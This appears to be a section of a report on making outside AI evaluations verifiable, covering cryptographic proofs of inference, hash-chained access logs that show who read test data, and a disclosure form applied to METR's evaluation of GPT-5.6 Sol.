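Other designs have different trade-offs. Sable suits open-weight models because its proofs are not zero-knowledge, and about 20,000 of them would leak a closed model's weights. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed by checking only samples of the calculation. Song, an independent researcher, also uses sampling and aims to cover the calculation as it really runs, along with the hidden prompts and reasoning. On a very small model of 0.6 billion parameters, producing one proof took about 570 seconds, 103 times as long as producing the answer. By default, Song's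 system can also accept an answer when the provider has skipped or altered just under half of the work. Lowering that limit to a tenth of the work requires over six times as many samples.

Remote attestation by a secure enclave slows computation far less, by about 3% to 15% on an H100 in the measurements Song cites, but the evaluator has to trust the chip.

*AViD Workshop 2026* points out that developers have their own reason to build such tools, which can help them detect insiders who tamper with their models. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that it had built a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks that outputs come from a specific set of weights. It also began signing all its internal token traffic, and the signing had already revealed one rare, harmless fault. These signatures give an outside evaluator little assurance while Anthropic holds the keys and the records,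 because the evaluator still has to take the company's word.

### Records of who opened the logs

If an employee read the tests but did nothing detectable with them, the evaluator can't discover this by comparing scores. The evaluator needs a record of who opened the stored text that the developer can't edit without being detected.

A hash chain provides this. For each entry e_i in the access record, the system calculates

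h_i = H(h_{i−1}, e_i),

where H is a hash function and h_{i−1} is the result for the previous entry. Each result therefore depends on everything before it. If someone deletes the line that records a manager opening the virology tests on Tuesday, every later hash changes. The developer can recalculate them all in seconds, so the chain is useful only if somebody else already holds a recent hash. Sending the evaluator one short hash every day is enough. The evaluator can later ask for the full record and recalculate the chain. Web browsers rely on a related system, certificate transparency, in which public logs make it hard for anyone to issue a false website certificate unnoticed.

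The hash should go to someone the developer's executives can't overrule. The evaluator is the obvious choice, with a regulator or an auditor keeping a second copy in case the two sides later dispute what the developer sent. If the developer doesn't want the evaluator to see its employees' names, the auditor can hold the full record and tell the evaluator only whether it names anyone outside the agreed list.

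A hash chain protects log entries once they are written, but it can't show that the system logged every reading of the text. An administrator might copy the text from a backup or straight from a disk, and the chain would stay intact. Having an outside party hold the encryption key reduces this risk, because staff must then ask that party to unlock the text, and each request leaves a record outside the company. This doesn't cover copies made while the model is processing the question, when the text has to be readable.

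Evidence that the tests were used in training would more likely be in the records of training jobs. Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities by 1 January 2027, and to have AI search them for suspicious behaviour by insiders. An evaluator could ask for one narrow search of such records, for any training job or experiment that read from the storage holding its tests. Anthropic would run the search itself unless it let an auditor do so. The records could also contain a good deal about what evaluators embedded at Anthropic look at.

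### A disclosure form for evaluation reports

Most readers of an evaluation can't run any of these checks, but they can judge its independence better if the evaluator states a few facts about the arrangement. The table fills in a nine-line form for METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026.

| Item | What METR disclosed | What METR left unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Host | OpenAI provided access through an API | Whose servers ran the model |
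| Account type | OpenAI arranged the access | Whether METR had a private key, and whether it compared results with a customer's account |
| Retention terms | Nothing | Whether OpenAI stored the prompts and answers, and for how long |
| Who could read the logs | Nothing | Which OpenAI staff or contractors had permission, and whether anyone used it |
| Model version | The final checkpoint and a "railfree" version, with the raw chain of thought available | An identifier or hash that would match the tested checkpoint to the released model |
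| Days | Nothing | When access began and ended |
| Quota | Nothing | The rate limit and the total number of tokens |
| Interruptions | Nothing | Any suspension, outage or change of checkpoint |
| Approval rights | OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post; METR could freely publish parts that relied only on information now public; the review changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone | Whether the review led to any minor changes |

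Developers and evaluators have argued most openly over approval, and METR gave the fullest answer on it. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish, because they were worried about their trade secrets.

Several of the blanks would have been easy to fill. In its earlier log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR reported the dates and the change of checkpoint, and said that zero data retention did not cover the model's reasoning. Bucknall and colleagues suggest that developers could publish version identifiers, which would let readers check whether two evaluations tested the same model.

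Only the developer can say who was able to read the logs, so the evaluator should ask in writing before the test and publish the answer, or say that the developer declined to answer. If a report doesn't give the retention terms, readers should assume the developer's default applied. For OpenAI's API, that means the company may have kept the tests for up to 30 days.
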